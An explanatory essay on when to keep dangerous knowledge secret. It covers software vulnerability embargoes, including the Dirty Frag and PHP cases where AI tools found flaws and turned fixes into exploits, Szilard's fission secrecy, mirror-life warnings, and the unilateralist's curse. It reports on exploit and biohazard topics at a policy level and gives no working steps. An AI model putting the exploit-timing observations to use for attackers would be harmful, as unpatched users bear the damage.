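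Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw and may add 14 if the fix is nearly ready. If the fix arrives within the 90 days, the team waits another 30 before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. When attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a fix exists, though it may change the date if attacks have begun or the threat is unusually serious. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allows 120 days.

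In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline falls. This gives companies that build on the product time to prepare to pass on the fix. It also shows everyone else where to look, which creates a small attention hazard.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. From 11 September 2026, they were due to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Discovery by a second honest finder doesn't trigger this duty. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the embargo can continue.

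A 90-day deadline makes sense only if certain assumptions hold, and Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, lists four of them in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. They are that the finder is probably the only person who has spotted the flaw, that anyone else who finds it will take their time, that the maker has a comfortable head start on the fix, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn the published fix into an attack. Anand thinks none of them still holds. In April 2026 he reported a flaw that let people get goods from an online shop for free, and the company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

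### What ends an embargo early

People usually reconsider an embargo after a second report, a leak, or an attack. A second report proves that somebody else could find the flaw. Its sender is willing to cooperate, so the main worry is that others may have found the flaw and told nobody. An attack shows that someone hostile has it, and secrecy then mostly keeps defenders uninformed, although it may still stop other attackers from learning about the flaw.

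Leaks vary more, because someone may reveal only that a serious flaw exists or may publish the fix itself. In 2023 Phoenix Technologies published its notice about LogoFAIL, a group of flaws, eight days before the agreed date and then took it down. According to jericho, one company quietly put its fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, into public code because it thought nobody would notice.

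The risk of a leak grows with the number of participants. If each has a 2% chance of leaking, an embargo between two companies has about a 96% chance of holding, but one between 20 companies has only about 67%. At some of those companies, dozens of people may see the report, including managers and lawyers as well as programmers.

### Good orders and lucky ones

In 2021 Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute published a model for judging how well disclosures go. It tracks the order of six events.

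| Letter | Event |
|---|---|
| V | The vendor, meaning the software's maker, learns of the flaw |
| F | A fix is ready |
| D | Users have installed the fix |
| P | The public learns of the flaw |
| X | Code that exploits the flaw is public |
| A | Somebody observes attacks |

Six events can occur in 720 orders, but most of these make no sense. A vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist, so V, F and D always come in that order. Householder and Spring also assume that the vendor hears of a flaw as soon as the public does, and that public exploit code immediately makes the public aware of the flaw. This leaves 70 possible histories.

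They judge a history by 12 comparisons between pairs of events. In nine of them, a step by the defenders (V, F or D) should come before P, X or A. In two more, the public should learn of the flaw before exploit code appears and before attacks begin. In the last, exploit code should be public before attacks begin, because defenders can study public code but can't prepare for an attack nobody has seen. Only the order V, F, D, P, X, A satisfies all 12. IBM's handling of differential cryptanalysis began in this order.

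A vendor can get a good order by luck, because attackers may have been looking elsewhere. To separate skill from luck, Householder and Spring calculate how often each good order would occur if every event that could come next were equally likely. At the start, four events are possible: V, P, X and A. In a quarter of histories, the attack comes before the vendor knows of the flaw. In the other three quarters, the vendor learns of the flaw before any attack, and from then on the fix and the attack are equally likely to come first. By luck alone, the fix would therefore be ready before attacks in 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%, of histories.

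The measure of skill is how much of the remaining distance to 100% the vendor has covered:

skill = (observed share − share expected by luck) / (1 − share expected by luck).

A vendor whose fixes came before attacks 90% of the time would score (0.9 − 0.375)/0.625, or 0.84, while one whose fixes came before attacks only 50% of the time would score 0.2.

The model's weak point is its assumption that all the events are equally likely. Attackers never use most flaws, so even a slow vendor's fixes will usually come before any attack, and the vendor may look more skilful than it is. The score is more useful for comparing a vendor with its own past, or with other vendors whose products attract similar attention. A single case is almost no evidence of skill. The model also has no event for a second honest report, although such a report makes P, X and A more likely to follow soon.

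### Dirty Frag

Linux developers often skip the long embargo. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, the blogger jefftk (2026) describes a "bugs are bugs" culture in which they fix a flaw in public as fast as they can, without mentioning that it affects security. They explain its importance only to a closed list of security engineers. They hope outsiders won't notice one more change among so many.

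In spring 2026 this approach failed in a case called Dirty Frag. A team had just published a serious Linux flaw called Copy Fail, and the researcher Hyunwoo Kim realised the fixes for it were insufficient. He shared a patch the same day. Nine hours after he reported one of the flaws, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported it too. Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributions, the companies and projects that package Linux for users, so that they could prepare updates together.

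The embargo broke on 7 May, five days early. jericho traces the break to the quiet fix. Brad Spengler, who often points out such fixes, posted a link to the changed code without comment. A researcher called _SiCk followed the link, worked out what the change repaired, then wrote and published an exploit. He said afterwards that he had no inside knowledge. Kim then declared the embargo over and posted the details with his own exploit.

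The Decoder attributes the embargo's end to third parties who had independently discovered and published the same class of flaw. The first account is more convincing because it draws on a timeline by the person who published. If that account is right, Chen's report didn't end the embargo. The report still showed that secrecy gave little protection, since Chen found the flaw without a leak.

In Householder and Spring's terms, the Linux developers had a fix before the public knew of the flaw, but users did not have one. No distribution had an update ready when the details began to circulate, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. The case also shows why F is hard to date when many vendors share the same code, since the developers had their fix while the distributions were still preparing theirs.

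Quiet fixes are likely to become easier to spot. jefftk gave a Linux change to three language models and asked whether it looked like a security patch, and all three answered yes. When he removed the description, one answer was a confident yes, one was "probably" and one was "probably not". He ran each test once and included no ordinary changes for comparison, so the models might also have labelled many harmless changes as security fixes. But anyone can repeat the test cheaply on every change to a program, and even with some false alarms, a watcher will have far fewer changes to read.

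### The PHP embargo

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit or fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). At the Foundation's request, the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July. A Calif researcher found an exploitable flaw on 11 August. OpenAI's own researchers found it the same day, and the security company Wiz found it later.

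Lbath and colleagues describe this as three parties reporting the same flaw within six weeks, which may overstate how independent the finders were. Calif and OpenAI were partners in the same programme, so their finds on the same day are weak evidence about what strangers would do. Tom's Hardware reports that Wiz found an additional flaw, but The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, summarising a report in WIRED, states that OpenAI and Wiz both found the flaws independently after Calif. Calif and OpenAI used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) explains that Wiz used it along with other models. The case therefore fits the earlier warning about finders who share a tool better than it fits a model of independent searches.

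The fix required major changes to PHP's core and took more than two months. The embargo held for most of that time, then collapsed within a day. The times below are in UTC. The first comes from Amazon, as quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). The rest come from the PHP Foundation's account, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

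| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to attack a decoy computer that Amazon runs to catch attackers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on forums and social media, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
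| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that packages software, publishes a version containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

Root.cz's *Připravte se na kritickou aktualizaci PHP* (2026) reports that PHP's security team, in its announcement, reserved the right to release the fix even sooner if details leaked or attacks began. An attacker had already tried the flaw on Amazon's decoy three days before the announcement. The advisory dates the attempt but not its discovery, so Amazon may have found it only later, when it went back through its records. A trigger of this kind works only if somebody is watching for attacks and tells the people who control the release.

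Amazon could not determine how the attacker had learned of the flaws. If someone inside the embargo leaked them, sharing them with fewer people would have been safer, but if the attacker found them independently, only a faster fix could have helped.

The leak on 20 October seems to have been innocent. A consultant who posted the flaws' numbers on Hacker News, a discussion site, later apologised and said that a contact, who had heard it from someone else, had told them there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* also reports that other people had leaked the news. Security teams use labels called the Traffic Light Protocol to mark who may know what, but these don't restrict the news once somebody passes it on without the label.

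Chainguard released the fix early on purpose. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by pointing out that he had consulted several researchers, made the fix available to everyone and told the group immediately afterwards. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could examine the fix while most users had to wait more than six hours for their own copies. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, since the other members of the embargo could not undo the release.

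The damage was smaller than many had feared. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. One likely reason is that modern computers randomize where programs sit in memory, which makes these flaws hard to exploit remotely. The alarm itself caused disruption. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency shut down the website that carried its advice.

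The two years before the embargo may matter more than its last day. According to a post-mortem described in Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), the maintainers weren't immediately concerned about the problem and argued over how to fix it without breaking other software. They had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". The maintainers had correctly judged how dangerous the flaw was in 2024, but better tools made that judgment out of date. Anyone who has set aside an idea as harmless has the same reason to look at it again when the tools improve.

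### Whether to treat AI-found flaws as public

Cases like these have divided the people who maintain software. Under Linux's documentation, developers should now treat a bug found with a language model as already public, according to Lbath and colleagues. Speakers for three widely used programs that look up internet addresses seem to have reached a similar view. Bachmeyer made the fullest argument for it in May 2026, writing that maintainers should refuse all embargoes for such flaws. He reasoned that the work of running an embargo can delay the fix, and that the delay has no benefit if an attacker has already run the same tool. He also thought duplicate reports could be a signal to end an embargo that had already begun.

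Bagnall, who works on Samba, countered that language models also make it easier to turn a fix or an announcement into an attack, so it matters more that everyone can install the fix at the same moment. Anand's experience supports this. With a model's help, he turned a published fix for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced people days. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* makes a broader case for embargoes, arguing that people who rush to publish first gain a little attention but leave everyone outside the embargo exposed for hours. Akamai sells protection against attacks and took part in the PHP response, so it has a stake in getting early notice.

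Both sides can be right about different flaws, because the answer depends on how much an embargo slows the fix. Suppose honest people report a flaw about once every four days, as with Anand's shop, and that there is one hostile finder for every ten honest ones. Hostile finders then arrive once every 40 days on average. If finders arrive at a constant rate λ per day, the expected number of days for which at least one of them has the flaw during an embargo of *T* days is

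*T* − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ.

| Length of embargo | Chance that a hostile finder appears | Expected days in hostile hands |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 12% | 0.3 |
| 14 days | 30% | 2.2 |
| 90 days | 89% | 54 |

Now suppose that working in public would produce the fix in two days, during which every attacker could use the flaw. A five-day embargo is clearly better, and a 14-day one probably is too, because its 2.2 days of exposure would usually be to one attacker rather than all of them. A 90-day embargo is much worse unless the extra attackers would do more than 25 times as much damage per day. The ratio of one to ten is a guess, and a flaw that ten people discover is easier to find than most. If fewer people found the flaw, longer embargoes would look better.

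These figures support jefftk's case for very short embargoes that shorten further as AI speeds up defenders. They also show where Bachmeyer's rule could go wrong. The PHP flaws took 71 days to fix after Calif found them. If the maintainers had treated them as public in August, attackers would have had weeks to use them before anybody could install a fix. More people might have helped write the fix, but probably not enough to finish it in days. Under the actual embargo, the first known attack attempt came four days before the release.

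The time a fix takes is therefore as important as how somebody found the flaw. It is also easier to check, because a finder can hide or forget which tools she used. In the PHP case, a person chose where to look before the model helped.

A shared release date also helps far more when software updates automatically than when people have to plan the upgrade. Some of Bagnall's colleagues are engineers who seem to plan upgrades to one large system full-time, yet their own computers update smaller programs automatically. A shared date does nothing for people whose software no longer gets fixes. When the PHP flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations were running versions without active support.

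### What the records show so far

Lbath and colleagues checked public records up to November 2026 and found neither attacks coming sooner after disclosure nor fixes coming later. One would expect the first change if embargoes were failing everywhere, and perhaps the second as reports pile up. In a sample of 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The most recent quarter was higher, at 148 days, but it contained only 28 fixed cases. Google's Chrome team fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, compared with 50 a few years earlier, and in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

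To measure attacks, they used a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Among flaws added to the catalogue within 90 days of being publicly recorded, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were in the catalogue by the day they were publicly recorded, with no trend. The security company Mandiant reports a fall in its own measure, the average time from a fix to the first attack, from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to minus seven in 2025, meaning that attacks typically came before the fix. But it had already fallen to five days by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

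These records are incomplete. The 2026 attack figures include only flaws recorded by mid-July, so they miss the PHP case. None of the sampled Zero Day Initiative notices credits an AI system, so they can't show how vendors cope with reports from AI systems. A median time to fix excludes flaws that nobody fixed. Of 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent directly to outside maintainers, only 165, or about 5%, had led to a fix by early November, though some were recent. When a maintainer never responds, the deadline mostly determines when attackers learn of the flaw.

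Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady times. Defenders may have handled many more reports without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using these tools widely, at least in ways the catalogue would record. The tools can make attacks faster. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners under Project Glasswing, turned published browser fixes into exploits within hours, and a freely downloadable model later attacked six releases of Firefox using only public information. If attackers are just late to adopt such tools, a deadline that was safe in 2026 could quickly become unsafe, and the catalogue would show the change only after the attacks.

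## Warning the other party, the authorities or the public

Most software flaws can be reported to a maintainer who wants to hear about them and can write a fix. Someone with a dangerous idea in physics or biology often has nobody like that to tell. The people who could stop the work are the people doing it, and they may want to carry on. Whoever holds the idea can write to them privately, ask an authority to step in, or tell everyone, and each option spreads the idea further than the one before.

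### Szilard's letter to Joliot

In 1935 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions for two years, proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes his prediction that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from his patent.

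The question became urgent in January 1939, when news reached New York that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard then learned of a telegram, opened by mistake, that described Frédéric Joliot's experiments in Paris as secret. He concluded, correctly, that Joliot was studying fission. But Joliot started his fission experiments only at about that time, so the telegram may have been about something else.

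On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. But in the letter, which survives in their correspondence, he asked only for Joliot's results and opinion. He said he was writing only because he might have to send a cable in a few weeks if physicists in New York decided to stop publishing. Szilard later remembered the letter as firmer than it was, saying in recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had told Joliot nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons.

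Joliot didn't answer. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to him, mentioning that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was. Fermi was famous, and his letter alerted the French to competition but didn't mention secrecy. They had heard about that from Szilard, who had no job. When no cable came for several weeks, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

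The physicists at Columbia had found the same thing independently. After German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in mid-March, Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding back the Columbia papers. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view, and the *Physical Review* delayed printing. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban, cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to the journals as usual, that the journals wait to print them, and that cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

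Physicists at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, two prominent British physicists offered their support, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted that secrecy would work. The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. When Szilard asked again, Joliot cabled that he wanted to publish at once. Columbia then gave up and released its own papers.

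Joliot's team had discussed the proposal at length. They believed that a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind anyone had seriously considered, a mass of tons of natural uranium. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. The team also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. The team also didn't expect papers passing among four countries to stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had made things worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already found what the French had just published, when the group had found a different and harmless effect.

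On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Weart attributes the start of official research in both countries to the French results.

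He also thinks that Szilard's plan nearly succeeded. This may be generous, since the French had already published that the neutrons existed before anyone sent them a clear request. Still, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, so withholding the number of neutrons might have gained several months. A holder who writes a letter like Szilard's would do better to ask for something specific at the start and have the best-known person who agrees with her sign it.

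### Priority and credit

The French team also risked losing the credit for its discoveries, and the money it needed to develop nuclear power, if others published first. Publishing was how it worked with its rivals, too. In a recording from the Nuclear Museum, a member of the French side remembered the two groups quoting each other's papers in "a kind of collaboration by publication".

Weisskopf's cable dealt with part of this problem, because the date a journal received a paper would show who had been first, even if the journal printed it years later. Suppose a laboratory considers joining a pact with four others, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its word. The chance that at least one breaks the pact is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. If the laboratory would lose 10 units of credit by being beaten into print, its average loss from joining is 3.4 units. If a dated manuscript saves seven of those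 10 units, the average loss falls to about 1. But a date can't attract money from backers who have never heard of the result.

In a letter to Szilard later in April, Joliot accepted an agreement in principle but wrote that it had to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. This condition protects the laboratories that join, but any laboratory that refuses can block the agreement.

Credit matters most to people who don't have much of it yet. In 1940 Szilard suggested supplementing the salaries of physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves and agreed not to publish, probably because younger colleagues at Columbia had objected to his earlier plans. Nothing seems to have come of the suggestion.

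### The American system of 1940

Szilard went on asking people one at a time. In February 1940 he held back his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it. Szilard answered that his own paper was secret, implying an official effort that didn't yet exist, and Turner agreed to wait. This approach worked only if Szilard heard about each paper in time. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed the first step of Turner's argument, in a paper by two Berkeley physicists who hadn't seen its connection with fission.

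Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile proposed screening all fission papers before publication. The official history dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. As chairman of a uranium subcommittee at the National Research Council, Breit asked journal editors to send him the papers. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research.

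Breit had several advantages over Szilard. Nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*, so he could reach authors he had never heard of by persuading a few editors. He wrote on behalf of a respected scientific body. Authors kept their claim to priority, and they had less reason to fear that foreigners would beat them, because physicists in France, Germany and Britain had stopped publishing on fission when the war began.

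The war also changed people's minds. Germany was defeating France as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Because so much changed between 1939 and 1940, nobody can say how well Breit's system would have worked in peacetime. Weart regards it as a unique case that the war made possible.

Its most important secret may have been Fermi and Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Columbia had decided to withhold the measurement shortly before Breit's system began. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.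 Some historians are more doubtful, because German officials also considered cost when they chose heavy water.

The silence had drawbacks too. British researchers, following French physicists who had escaped to England, also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and the American figure could have corrected their view. The silence was also what Flyorov noticed.

### Asking an authority to stop a publication

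An authority can stop people from publishing when they would ignore a private warning, but only if it has the legal power and acts before the idea gets out some other way. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and unclassified documents, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. George Rathjens, a professor at MIT who had seen a draft, urged the editors not to publish it. When they declined, he sent his copy to the Department of Energy.

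The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which it read as making information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who works it out has never seen a classified document. In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would violate its freedom of speech, while a mistaken ruling against the government could open the way to nuclear annihilation. This reasoning supports acting even when the harm is unlikely, because the possible loss is so large.

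The order lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had followed the case, included similar material in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

The judge's order bound the magazine but not Hansen, and the publicity had given people like him a reason to look for the same information. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland's article was close enough to the truth to worry about. Without the lawsuit, readers would have had to guess whether a freelance writer had got it right. The delay probably achieved little, because building a hydrogen bomb takes far more than an outline of the principle.

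The British government had avoided this problem with Szilard's patent in the 1930s. Szilard himself had asked for secrecy, so nobody needed to go to court, and few people knew there was anything to look for. A report to the authorities is therefore more likely to work if the author of the idea will cooperate, or if officials can act without announcing that they have done so.

### When the authority wants the idea

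An authority may also decide to develop the hazard. After the pact with the French failed, Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, the letter warned of German research on nuclear weapons and urged an American effort to counter it. Szilard chose Einstein partly because Roosevelt knew who Einstein was.

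Einstein's letter had little effect at first. It led to a government committee under Lyman Briggs, which Szilard hoped would control publication as well as support research. At a committee meeting in April 1940, he got no more than an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves. The American programme became large only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so the letter was just one of its causes.

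By 1945 Szilard opposed using the bomb in war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he gave a memorandum with his arguments to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, who refused to share it with President Truman. Szilard then drafted a petition for the project's scientists and technicians to sign, but the United States dropped the bombs in August.

Szilard had asked for the programme, so the government hadn't misused his warning, but he had very little influence over the programme once it existed. The letters that German and British physicists sent after reading the French paper also led their governments to support research.

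A holder who wants an authority to suppress an idea should therefore ask whether that authority would gain from having it. A defence ministry might want a new weapon, while an agency that regulates laboratory safety has less use for one. The holder should count this risk when deciding whether to report. With the earlier invented figures, reporting was better than doing nothing when the chance that the group was pursuing the hazard was above 33%. An added one in five chance that the authority would start its own programme and do 100 units of harm would raise that threshold to 56%.

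### Mirror life

A public warning makes most sense when the people who need it are too scattered to contact one by one and hardly anyone could soon misuse the information. Mirror life comes close to meeting both conditions. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and uses mostly right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should without strong evidence that it would be safe.

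They supported the argument with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade them and cause severe infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of the group had seen creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger.

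The group wanted to start a discussion among scientists, funders and governments while the technology was still, by their estimate, at least a decade away. Anyone who wanted to misuse the warning would still face that decade of difficult and expensive work. Researchers and funders could change their plans at once, and would lose little by doing so because few projects depended on making a whole mirror organism.

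Silence would also have hidden very little, because the goal of building mirror cells was already public. Most people in the field knew of the idea but didn't know it was dangerous. In 2019, the National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two university projects that aimed to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress.

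RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* also argues for openness. The materials and skills exist around the world, so secrecy wouldn't work, and it could make rival countries suspicious of each other. RAND therefore recommends working with China from the start, whereas Szilard's pact deliberately left out the dictatorships. The difference between the two hazards supports both choices. A nuclear bomb gives the country that has it an advantage over others, but an uncontrolled mirror bacterium would also threaten the country that made it, so a rival is more likely to listen to a warning about it.

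### Critics and results

Some scientists think the alarm, or a ban, is premature. In the Straits Times article, co-hosts of a meeting on mirror life accept that many of the risks are extrapolations, and that nobody could confirm some of them without making the organism. British government science advisers have noted that mirror molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on the news site kz24.news. The critics may be right about the biology, but their point about timing resembles the reaction Szilard predicted in 1935. If the danger is real, making the organism to settle the question might cause the disaster.

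Scientists also disagree about how early in the work towards a mirror bacterium a ban should begin. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, so a ban that starts too early would block new drugs. But a ban on only the last step would let laboratories develop nearly everything a mirror bacterium needs. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* points out that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to monitor.

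Official bodies have nevertheless responded quickly. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held meetings in 2025, and one in Singapore followed in September 2026. The group that issued the warning organises further discussions through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. At the fund's request, the US National Academies held a workshop and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium.

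The firmest step was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, which ends federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous research. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) quotes a footnote that extends the funding ban to the creation of mirror organisms. The policy does not stop privately funded work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the administration wants a law to manage the risks of such work, which would need congressional approval. It also reports that no government had yet outlawed work on mirror life.

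The warning was not the only reason for this. The policy came from a 2025 presidential order on research that makes viruses and other microbes more dangerous, so officials already had a place to add mirror organisms. The policy has also alarmed people who favour regulation. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told reporters that it could be both too loose and too strict. People who issue a public warning can't choose which other restrictions an authority will include in its policy.

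There is better evidence that the warning persuaded scientists. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall have long defended research that alters dangerous viruses, and Simon Wain-Hobson has long attacked it. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson acknowledges that Imperiale and Casadevall concluded in June 2026 that nobody should make mirror organisms, and he agrees with them on this. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the original warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. But they could easily have missed a secret project, and few people were trying before the warning.

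The estimate of a decade may also be out of date. The UN advisers, quoted by BBC Science Focus, wrote that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing". The Straits Times article cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who argued in January 2026 that sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the time needed.

### IBM's silence

IBM's team warned nobody outside a small circle about differential cryptanalysis. It kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency, which both intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Don Coppersmith later explained that publishing the design principles of IBM's cipher would have revealed the attack and reduced America's advantage in cryptography.

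The two hazards called for different treatment. Anyone who understood differential cryptanalysis could try it on existing ciphers with an ordinary computer, but nobody can make a mirror bacterium just by reading about one. IBM had also already protected its own cipher, so its users didn't need a warning.

Engineers at the Japanese company NTT did need a warning. They published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, apparently without knowing about the attack, and Biham and Shamir later used the attack to break it. The secrecy also damaged trust in DES. Because IBM wouldn't explain some of its design choices, critics suspected for years that the National Security Agency had hidden a weakness in it. But the unexplained parts made DES stronger against this attack.

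Whether silence was right therefore depends on whose interests count. Silence protected users of DES and probably helped American intelligence, but it left people who relied on weaker ciphers vulnerable. An organization with no interest in reading other people's messages might have advised IBM to warn other designers privately, although each of them would then have learned how to attack everyone else's ciphers.

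### Why to consult others first

One person can usually send a letter, report a group or publish a warning without anyone else's agreement. Warnings are therefore subject to the unilateralist's curse, as the early release of the PHP fix was. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who named the curse, say it comes from mistakes in judgment, because the person who most overestimates the value of acting tends to decide for everyone.

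Suppose a public warning about some idea would do more harm than good, and each person who knows of the idea has a 10% chance of misjudging this and issuing one. If five people know of it and decide independently, the chance that at least one issues a warning is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With 20 people it is 88%, even though each person is just as careful.

If the five decide by majority instead, the group errs only when at least three of them are wrong at once, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. Fermi accepted a rule of this kind in March 1939, when he let the majority at Columbia delay papers he wanted to publish. Joliot's team had no part in that decision and could defeat it alone by publishing its own results.

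Voting can also stop a warning that would do good. Suppose the danger is so unfamiliar that each of the five has only a 40% chance of recognising that a warning is worthwhile. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one speaks up is 92%, but if they vote, the chance of a majority in favour is only 32%. Szilard was in a similar position in 1935, when he would have lost a vote among leading British physicists. Consulting others still makes sense in such a case, because the holder may learn something, but she has less reason to treat their disapproval as final.

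The figures also depend on people making mistakes independently. Colleagues with the same training may all overlook the same problem, so the holder should include somebody from another field. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how enthusiasm for creating mirror bacteria began to fade when synthetic biologists discussed it with scientists in other fields. For some of the people who later signed the warning, these conversations may have mattered more than anything that followed its publication.

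Andrew Critch gave similar advice in the 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast mentioned earlier. He told people with a potentially dangerous idea not to write a blog post about it right away. They should first find three trusted people who reason well about such risks and ask them to think about the consequences and whom to tell next. After a few days, they can tell a few more people, and continue this way until it is clear either that the idea is harmless or what to do about it. He compared this to releasing a new software feature to a few users first, in case it crashes the whole network.

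Critch thought people should do this even when an idea is probably harmless. If 100 people each release an idea that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

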